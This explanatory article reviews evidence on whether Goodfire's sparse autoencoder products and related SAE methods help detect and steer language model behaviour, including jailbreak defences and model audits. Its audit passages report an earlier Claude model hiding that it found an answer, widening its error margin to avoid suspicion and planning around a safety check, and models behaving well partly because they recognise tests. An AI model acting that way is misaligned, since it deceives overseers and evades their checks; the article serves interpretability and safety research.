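# Goodfire and the debate over whether sparse autoencoders are useful for AI safety

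## What are sparse autoencoders, and what did Goodfire build on them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. Goodfire is a San Francisco company that works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. In December 2024 it launched Ember, a service that let developers inspect and adjust Meta's Llama language models through SAEs.

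Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) appeal to people working on AI safety because they might make a model's behaviour easier to monitor and control. If dangerous knowledge or deceptive behaviour corresponds to separate, named parts of the model, people can watch for those parts and turn them down. But during 2025, several groups found that simpler methods did some of these jobs better, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back its SAE research. Researchers have argued since then about what SAEs are good for, and Goodfire had a larger stake in the answer than most because it built its first products on SAEs.

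### Why neurons looked unreadable

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Goodfire's SAEs for language models work mainly on the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. In Pythia-70M, a small model that early SAE researchers studied, the residual stream holds 512 numbers per token. Each activation is therefore a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of the 512 numbers.

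In some layers, each number is the output of a single neuron. Few neurons in language models respond to only one kind of text, such as legal language, so it is hard to tell from one neuron's output what the model is computing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

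The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five properties of its input in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important properties when all five were nearly always present, but it kept all five when each was absent 90% of the time, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap makes one active property look like faint traces of its neighbours, but this does little harm when properties are rare, because they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

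Researchers, including at Goodfire, have recently challenged the superposition account. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one modern language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Goodfire chose its tools in 2024, before either result was available.

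### How an SAE works

If concepts share too few dimensions, one way to separate them is to use an SAE, which describes each activation with a larger set of features. Each feature has a fixed direction in activation space and a strength that varies from token to token, and for any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. This sparsity makes it feasible to recover the concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that for a single linear map to recover every combination of active concepts, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of their number, while methods that exploit sparsity can work with a width that grows only in proportion to that number.

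An SAE learns its features from a large set of unlabeled activations, without anyone specifying the features in advance. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons to train SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation into feature strengths:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here x is the activation and h is the list of strengths. E is a grid of learned weights with one row per feature, so that Ex gives every feature a score, and b holds a learned offset for each score. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

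x̂ = Dh + c

The result, x̂, is the rebuilt activation. Each column of the grid D is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies every direction by its strength, adds up the results, and adds a learned offset, c. Training adjusts E, b, D and c so as to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by λ, a weight the researchers choose. Without something to encourage sparsity, an SAE with many more features than dimensions could copy its input exactly without helping to explain it. Later designs encourage sparsity in other ways, for example by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

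An example with two dimensions and three features shows the trade-off between the two terms. Suppose the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the rows of E are the same three directions, and the activation is (3, 4.5). Having three features in two dimensions is superposition, and it makes both coordinates polysemantic. The first coordinate, for example, rises when either the first or the third feature is active. The scores are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. Adding offsets of −4.5, −4.5 and −0.4 and then applying the ReLU gives strengths of 0, 0 and 5. With c at zero, the decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and rebuilds (3, 4), leaving an error of (0, 0.5), which is 0.25 when squared.

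Other strengths would rebuild the activation exactly, at the price of a larger penalty:

| Strengths of the three features | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0.25 | 5 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0.5, 5 | (3, 4.5) | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 3, 4.5, 0 | (3, 4.5) | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.75 |

With λ at 1, the description with a single feature has the lowest loss of the three, so the SAE drops the leftover (0, 0.5). With λ at 0.1, using a second feature for the leftover gives a lower loss. The choice of λ therefore determines how much of the activation the SAE drops, and the loss doesn't distinguish noise from a detail that a safety researcher is looking for.

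Training gives features directions and strengths but not names, so researchers usually name a feature by showing another language model some texts on which the feature was active and asking what the texts have in common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) then had the language model use each description to predict the feature's strength on new text, and scored the feature by the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. On average, their features scored well above single dimensions of the residual stream and above two standard statistical decompositions. But scores varied even among the first five features in one layer, where one for the letter W scored 0.55 and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The advantage over other methods also almost vanished in the final layer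 of the model being studied.

Bricken and colleagues also looked for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working, comparable to the test loss of an ordinary network, but found no satisfactory one. An SAE can have a low loss and plausible labels and still be of little use, so evidence of its usefulness has to come from tasks that people care about.

### Probes and steering

Two kinds of task dominate the later tests. The first is detecting whether a given concept is present. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations using labelled examples. It learns one weight for each number in the activation and classifies the concept as present when the weighted sum passes a threshold. An SAE probe is trained the same way, but on the feature strengths instead of the activations. In the example above, a linear probe would receive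 (3, 4.5), while an SAE probe would receive (0, 0, 5) without the leftover (0, 0.5). The two tools are closely related, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

The second task is to change what a model does through feature steering, which means raising or lowering the strengths of chosen features while the model runs. The software encodes the activation, sets aside the leftover that the SAE failed to rebuild, changes a feature's strength, decodes, adds the leftover back, and passes the result to the next layer. In the example, doubling the third feature from 5 to 10 would give (6, 8) from the decoder and (6, 8.5) after the leftover is added back. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic researchers increased the strength of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and the resulting chatbot brought the bridge into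 every answer.

### Goodfire's SAE products

Eric Ho, Daniel Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024, according to *Goodfire*, a page by Lightspeed, one of its investors. Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup. McGrath had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. In April 2025, it announced a $50 million funding round (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). The investors included Anthropic, whose researchers had done much of the early work on superposition and SAEs.

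Goodfire's first public tool, a research preview released in September 2024, was a chat window for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an SAE attached to the residual stream at layer 19. Users could see which features had most influenced a reply and turn them up or down. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the design, which uses the encoder, decoder and loss given above. The team trained the SAE on activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, because features from ordinary web text did not transfer as well to chat. Anthropic's Claude wrote the feature labels.

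Goodfire acknowledged several faults in the preview. Some features reliably changed the model's output, while very similar ones had little or no effect. The SAE often learned several "echo" features that responded to similar inputs, so suppressing a behaviour could require turning down more than one. Labels were weak for many of the most influential features, which tended to be active on punctuation and special formatting tokens. Claude's labels described the token but missed the information about context that the feature carried. These faults all matter for safety work. For example, someone who turns down one feature to suppress a harmful behaviour may leave its echoes active.

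Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted programming interface for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on December 23, 2024. It later used the name for a broader platform. In the launch announcement, Goodfire called features its "core abstraction" and said developers could search for features, read and change their strengths, or have a tool named Auto Steer pick features from a short written request. The company removed features that it associated with harmful content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath invited safety researchers to apply for access to the removed features.

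Two demonstrations came with the launch. The first was a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. When Goodfire's software found a jailbreak pattern in the features, it turned up a feature for refusal. The team tested this on jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public test set. Goodfire wrote that the method could make a model drastically more robust "without affecting performance, latency or cost". It presented the result as a chart and gave no success rates in the text. *Jailbreak Resistance*, Goodfire's accompanying guide for developers, repeats "drastically" and gives no figure either. Neither text compares the method with another defence, such as a firmer instruction in the prompt or a linear probe that blocks suspicious requests.

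For the second demonstration, the team sorted financial news by sentiment. It built a decision tree, a classifier that asks a short series of yes-or-no questions, on just three features: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The tree was right 75% of the time. This time Goodfire mentioned other methods, writing that initial tests suggested gains in speed and cost over few-shot prompting (putting a few solved examples in the prompt) and fine-tuning (training the model further). It gave no figures for those gains and did not report the accuracy of a linear probe on the same activations, which would have been the closest baseline for comparison. The result shows that three named features carry a good deal of information about sentiment and that a person can follow how the tree uses them, but it doesn't show whether using an SAE helped or hurt accuracy.

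In January 2025, Goodfire publicly released the SAEs behind Ember. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B works at layer 19 and averages 91 active features per token, while the one for Llama 3.3 70B works at layer 50 and averages 121. According to *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the team tested steering with targets such as "talk like a pirate" and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the replies from 0 to 10. The announcement gives no score for the obvious baseline of asking the model to talk like a pirate.

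Goodfire's last SAE release of this early period, in April 2025, was for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Goodfire trained one SAE on general reasoning and one on mathematics, and found features for behaviours such as backtracking. Steering failed at the very start of the model's reasoning and worked only after a stock opening phrase. Pushing some features too hard made the model return to its original behaviour before it became incoherent. Goodfire wrote in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* that SAEs have known limitations and do not "solve the overarching problem of mechanistic interpretability", but called them a central part of the current toolbox.

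### Detection, control and discovery

The hopes behind these products predate the company. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues listed what a good set of features would allow. Three items on their list have shaped the debate: monitoring a network for a particular feature (detection), changing its behaviour in predictable ways (control), and showing what it has learned from its data (discovery).

Detection and control start from a concept that someone has already named, whereas discovery aims to find new concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this the central distinction in judging SAEs. Among Goodfire's launch claims, sorting financial news is detection, and blocking jailbreaks is control triggered by detection. Its only discovery claim was that early partners were using Ember to find new scientific knowledge in specialised models. For detection and control, SAEs compete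 with linear probes trained on collected examples and with instructions written into the prompt, but neither alternative is available to someone who does not yet know what concept to look for.

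## Do SAE features detect harmful or private content better than simpler probes?

Unlike an SAE, a linear probe learns from labelled examples, so it should perform better on test data that resemble its training data. SAE researchers hoped SAEs would do better on out-of-distribution data, which differ in kind from the training data. Safety monitors constantly receive such data because people who want to misuse a model keep changing how they ask.

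The hope was that probes limited to a few SAE features would learn fewer shortcuts than ordinary linear probes. A linear probe can put weight on every number in an activation, which makes it easy to fit accidental patterns in the training data. If the harmful prompts in its training set all happen to be instructions and many of the harmless ones are questions, it can score well partly by treating question marks as a sign of harmlessness, and then miss a harmful question. When a probe can use only a few SAE features, and some of the available features represent danger or violence, training should select those, and they should carry over to new data.

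### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this idea in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They trained probes to detect whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, had a harmful purpose, regardless of whether the model would comply. The 4,046 training examples came from two public datasets, one of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and wrapped harmful-looking text in innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The 3,850 out-of-distribution test examples came from other datasets and used jailbreak prompts that were not in the training data. The team used activations from layer 20, where probing worked most reliably.

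They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on held-out data of the same kind, and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on the single best SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Using five or more features closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. These larger probes were near-perfect on familiar data, but their scores fell more than the linear probe's when the data changed, contrary to the team's prediction.

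The SAEs had learned from ordinary text formatted as user prompts rather than real chats, which might have put them at a disadvantage. So Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap to the linear probe, and several variations on the extra training made no clear difference.

To test whether the SAE discards information that probes use, they also trained linear probes on its reconstructions of the activations. Using the reconstructions lowered the probe's score by only 0.0018 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 out of distribution, or 0.039 with the chat-trained SAE. The discarded information was therefore nearly irrelevant on familiar data but mattered noticeably more on the harder, out-of-distribution data.

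Smith and colleagues were unsure why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not reduce to a handful of simpler concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. Their SAEs may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. Or the SAEs may have represented the accidental patterns as clearly as the real ones, so making the probe sparse would not favor the real ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were true.

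SAEs did help the team in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, so an SAE helped the linear probe achieve its excellent score.

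### A wider test on 113 datasets

A single task might suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on subjects ranging from grammar to whether a headline ran on the front page. They asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had other tools. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then recorded its score on separate test data. They repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. This guards against the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

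With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. Adding SAE probes didn't meaningfully raise the average in either case. With up to half the training labels flipped, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression, the standard linear probe, in a direct comparison. On eight datasets with altered test data, logistic regression generalised better.

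One of those eight shows how a feature with a good label can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and one feature did this almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its score dropped to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label described what it did in English but did not indicate that it would fail in French.

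Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain a 2024 result from Anthropic researchers, who had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations at flagging biology-related misuse when both could use every token of a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use all tokens but limited raw-activation probes to the last one, the share of datasets on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probes could also use the whole prompt, through a learned weighting of its tokens.

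The same thing happened with debugging datasets. SAE features exposed wrong labels in a grammar dataset and showed that AI-written texts in another dataset tended to end in a full stop while human ones ended in a space, but logistic regression turned out to expose both problems too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels said the SAE method was much easier in practice because public tools for browsing features already exist. They also thought logistic regression might miss a shortcut that was only the second or third most important in a dataset. These advantages help a person checking data, but they are not evidence that SAE features are better at detection.

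The two studies support each other, but they are not independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, worked on both.

### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They no longer expected SAEs to be a game changer and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They wrote that the probing results alone would not have changed their course. They also considered a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model with SAEs, Kantamneni and colleagues' results, Apollo Research's finding that linear probes were better at detecting deception, and AxBench, a benchmark on which simpler methods steered models better than SAEs did. They did not urge others to stop working on SAEs, which they still expected to be useful for exploring mysterious failures in models.

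The team went further in December 2025 with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes its move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on safety problems with measurable tests, trying the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 building SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity, but in hindsight thought this had taught it little about what SAEs could do. It called SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but recommended building a labelled dataset whenever researchers know what they are looking for.

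Google DeepMind nevertheless released more SAEs that same month. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing these tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority and offers the release as a tool for other researchers.

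### Was probing a fair test?

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's co-founder, responded on X to the March decision. He preferred to talk about "interpreter models", Goodfire's term for SAEs and other models trained to explain another model's internals. He wrote that the company was attached to the goal, not the details of the method. He was excited by learning without labels, which he called "the only way to actually learn something new".

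Nanda replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would not only help with discovery but also represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely, and that his team had tested those stronger hopes. He still found discovery promising. He stressed that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and known faults such as missing features, rather than a single experiment.

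Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the sparse probing experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not how well an SAE breaks activations down. Even if an SAE did this perfectly, with every feature understandable and nothing left out, a probe restricted to a few features might generalise no better than an ordinary one. If relying on a few sensible concepts does not help classifiers generalise, he argued, the result counts against interpretability in general at least as much as against SAEs. A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly argued that a model may have no feature for whether one sentence follows from another. Even an ideal SAE would then lack one, while an ordinary probe could still combine many weak clues.

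This objection is convincing for the sparse probes, but it doesn't cover all of DeepMind's evidence. The probes on rebuilt activations could use every number in them and didn't depend on any assumption about sparsity. If DeepMind's SAEs had left nothing out, these probes would have matched probes on the original activations, but they didn't. Nanda also replied to Marks that people want to detect harmful intent in practice, so a large gap to linear probes counts against SAEs whatever the reason for it.

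Marks proposed a use of SAEs that he considered a fairer test. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had a classifier that wrongly relied on gender when sorting short biographies. They switched off the features that seemed to concern gender, without labelled data that isolated gender. He thought most of the value of interpretability lay in cases like this, where researchers know what worries them but cannot collect data that isolate it. He put perhaps 35% of the value in finding problems nobody had anticipated. Another participant doubted that researchers would often lack the data, since they could put the same effort into making it. Marks also acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies later proved to work well too.

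### Discovery in audits of real models

If SAEs are mainly useful for discovery, they should help auditors find problems they did not know to look for. Marks and colleagues had tried this in an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. But Marks wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact wording, had also been a good baseline in the game. He took this as a sign that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had thought. Auditors who cannot see the training data cannot use semantic search on it.

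Anthropic has since used SAEs on models it was about to release. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on the model's safety tests, compared how strongly features activated at different stages of training, using scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. One feature, labelled "fake or suspicious content", grew much stronger. When researchers suppressed it, the model behaved worse in 50 audit scenarios, for example by training on user data marked as off limits. This suggested that the model's good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising them as tests.

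The researchers had looked at what changed during training and found a feature that mattered, but it was a poor detector. On 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, this feature and three related ones separated misbehaviour from good behaviour only slightly better than chance when the model had not mentioned being tested. Anthropic stressed that the classification was "quite weak".

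In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features to examine incidents of bad behavior. In one, an earlier version of the model came across the answer to a task in a database search, submitted it without saying so, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active during the search, which suggested that the model found the answer by accident, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model also wrote down much of its reasoning, so a reader could see most of what happened without the features. The features revealed more in another incident, where those for secrecy and evasion were active while the model planned a way around a safety check in text that mentioned neither.

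The same report describes tasks where SAEs helped less. Anthropic could not trace changes in behaviour during the later stages of training to particular features, but a plain text search of the training data sometimes explained them. To measure whether the model recognised tests without saying so, a concept the researchers already had in mind, they used probes and a tool that describes activations in words. The report shows that a leading lab chose SAEs for open-ended investigation after the probing results were known, but it does not provide a controlled comparison of audits with and without SAEs.

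### Private data at Rakuten

Goodfire's main counter-evidence on detection is *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025. It describes a system for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a large Japanese technology company. The system had to mark the exact tokens to remove, in both English and Japanese. For privacy reasons, the team could not train the system on customers' messages, so it used messages written by a language model for training and real ones for testing.

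The detectors use activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 12, using English and Japanese text. It then compared SAE probes with probes on raw activations, choosing the best classifier for each, and with attention probes, which can combine information from several tokens. On real messages, the SAE probes found a larger share of the private items than any other probe, and their performance dropped less between synthetic and real data. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes in what Goodfire called the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model.

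The strongest alternative to the SAE probes was DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned on the same synthetic data. It matched the SAE probes when private items had to be marked exactly and beat them when marking at least half of an item was enough. Goodfire acknowledged that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice, but argued that a company can keep adding new probes to a model it already runs, at almost no cost and without disturbing the old ones.

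Two other results are good reasons to use a probe of some kind, but they are little evidence for SAEs in particular. When asked directly to find private data, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score, which penalises both missed items and false alarms, of 51%, while the SAE probe on the same model reached 96%. The probe was also 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, at comparable accuracy. Goodfire noted that probes on raw activations save just as much.

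Goodfire was surprised that SAE probes won at all and offered four possible explanations:

| Goodfire's explanation | Evidence for and against |
|---|---|
| The change from synthetic to real data was larger than in earlier studies | SAE probes also won on synthetic test data in Japanese and in mixed languages, so this cannot be the whole explanation |
| The SAE was smaller, with 8 features per dimension instead of the usual 32 or so | Kantamneni and colleagues found that size mattered little, and Goodfire's Japanese-only SAE won with 32, but neither test involved out-of-distribution data |
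| The task was to classify single tokens, not whole prompts | Plausible, but nobody compared the two on the same data |
| Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B handles less well | SAE probes did not win on English-only data |

Language is the explanation with the most support. The English-only exception is not a clean comparison, because it comes from synthetic test data and separately trained SAEs, but it matches the English-only studies in which SAE probes lost. Goodfire had also trained its SAE on Japanese text, so the "living room" feature's failure when the language changed may not count against this explanation.

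Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product and a co-author of the Rakuten study, later described its result as an exception in a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. She said Goodfire had first tried SAE probes for detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and private data, but probes on raw activations seemed to do better in many cases. She was "not down on SAEs at all", but said their concepts were sometimes less clean and accurate than the company had expected. She attributed much of the success at Rakuten to noisy data, and said SAEs had not had the same advantage where the data were good.

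Some evidence supports her explanation. When Goodfire corrupted between 1% and 50% of its training labels, SAE probes generally held up better, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage on average, although in their grammar dataset a single SAE feature judged the mislabelled sentences better than logistic regression did. The choice of classifier may explain part of the disagreement. Nearly all the probes in Goodfire's noise tests were random forests, which combine many decision trees and typically split on one number at a time. That suits SAE features better than raw activations, where a concept is spread over many numbers. Goodfire did not report results for a linear probe trained on the same corrupted labels.

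## Does steering with SAE features control a model reliably?

Detecting a concept only requires reading a model's activations, but steering changes them, which can unintentionally damage other abilities. In Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024), Ho argued that steering was worthwhile because developers who rely on prompts soon hit diminishing returns, while steering lets them adjust a trait such as conciseness by degrees. He called it "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". Ember's jailbreak defence also depended on steering.

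### What a steering edit does

In the notation used earlier, a steering edit sets the strength of one feature, number j, to a chosen value α, which researchers call clamping. With h′ as the edited strengths and e = x − x̂ as the leftover, the next layer receives:

x′ = Dh′ + c + e

Because e equals x − Dh − c, most of this cancels:

x′ = x + (α − hⱼ)dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the feature's direction, so clamping the feature just adds a multiple of dⱼ to the activation. The SAE supplies the direction and the feature's current strength, but a direction from any other source can be added in the same way. Steering tests therefore largely compare directions and ways of choosing them.

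In the earlier example, doubling the third feature moved the activation from (3, 4.5) to (6, 8.5), nearly doubling its length from about 5.4 to 10.4. Later layers learned to work with activations of ordinary size, which may be why strong edits can garble text. One feature usually accounts for much less of a real activation than in this example, but researchers also push features far beyond their normal range. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum. When asked for the best way to get to a shop down the street, the model then recommended walking across the bridge instead of just walking.

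*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) offers some evidence that unusual activations are part of the problem. The researchers trained a second model on a Llama model's activations and used it to pull edited activations back towards the normal range. In a test on 500 random SAE features, the corrected edits produced text that fitted the features' descriptions better than uncorrected edits did at the same level of fluency.

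### How Auto Steer chose its edits

Goodfire's *Quickstart* guide to Ember lists three ways to find features to edit: searching by meaning, comparing two datasets, and Auto Steer. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer worked in four steps:

1. It generated contrasting examples, some that showed the behaviour and some that didn't.
2. It looked for SAE features that distinguished the two groups.
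3. It optimised the values to which those features should be set.
4. It returned a short list of features and values, which the developer could apply to the model.

This saved developers from browsing thousands of labels. But the features that distinguish funny text from other text are not necessarily the ones that make a model write funny text.

Goodfire had already found that steering a single feature could make a model get facts wrong. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), the team strengthened one feature to make the model talk like a pirate, then asked it about the Andromeda Galaxy. At a strength of 0.4 a few pirate phrases appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong, and the model shrank distances and converted them to nautical units. At 1.4 every factual claim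 was false, yet Claude, which graded the answers for coherence and pirate style, still gave a high score. The team did not know how steering damaged the model's recall of facts.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of controlling a model. The task was to make Gemma 2 models work a given concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. For the concept "baseball" and the instruction "Write a poem", a good answer would be a readable poem that involves baseball. The 500 concepts came from feature labels in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs.

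A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it included the concept (C), whether it followed the instruction (I), and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any component score makes the overall score zero, so an edit scores zero overall if it is too weak to bring in the concept or strong enough to turn the answer into nonsense.

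Prompting scored highest, with an average of 0.894 out of 2. For this baseline, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. SAE features scored 0.165, below even DiffMean at 0.239. DiffMean's steering direction is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't.

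DiffMean outperformed SAEs, but unlike them it needs labelled examples. Wu and colleagues also noted that poor feature labels were partly to blame for the SAE result. If a label is wrong, the SAE edit pushes the model towards some other concept, while the prompt still specifies the right one. But DiffMean also scored poorly, so bad SAE labels cannot be the only reason adding a direction did so much worse than prompting.

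### Two tests of Auto Steer

AxBench steered with one feature at a time, while Auto Steer could combine several and optimise their values. Eitan Sprejer tested Goodfire's tool directly in January 2025 and reported the week-long project in *Mind the Coherence Gap*. He gave Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B ten goals, such as being creative or professional, with 30 prompts for each. Most prompts were open-ended, such as a request for a story about a cat. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

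Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still produced less of the requested behaviour than adding the request to the prompt. Doing both produced the strongest behaviour, but coherence dropped then too. In one bad failure, Auto Steer was supposed to make a story about a magical forest more creative, but the model wrote "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas" and continued in the same way.

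Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, followed this up with a larger test on the same two models. They used 14 goals and 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and asked the models to reason before answering. This let them measure whether steering damaged the models' ability to get answers right:

| Model and method | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Correct answers |
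|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

The damage varied greatly between goals. The 8B model scored 60.8% when Auto Steer was asked for a concise style, but only 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve, when it was asked for an educational and accessible one. Some of these errors were responses that didn't give an answer in the required form, which Sprejer and colleagues counted as wrong. They found that these responses were usually incoherent.

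Auto Steer made text less coherent in both tests, but it produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting in only one of them. The choice of questions may explain the difference, because an instruction to be creative is easy to follow when writing a story, while an exam question encourages a dry, analytical answer. On the 70B model, adding the request to an exam question raised the behaviour score by only 0.02. This small effect also weakens the study's conclusion that prompting offers the best balance, since prompting may have preserved the larger model's accuracy because it barely changed the behaviour. A fairer comparison would match the methods on how much of the requested behaviour they produce.

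Sprejer and colleagues tested only Auto Steer's default strength, so a weaker setting might have preserved more of the accuracy. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the only judge of behaviour and coherence, without checking its judgements against people's, though the accuracy figures don't depend on it. Both tests used models from 2024. Most of the goals concerned style. Sprejer and colleagues considered some relevant to safety, such as being persuasive or misleading, but we can infer little even from those about whether steering can stop a model from helping with a crime. The two tests also aren't independent, since Sprejer led both.

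Goodfire does not appear to have replied publicly to AxBench or to either test of Auto Steer. It deprecated Ember's public API in February 2026, the same month the larger test came out.

### Bad labels or bad features?

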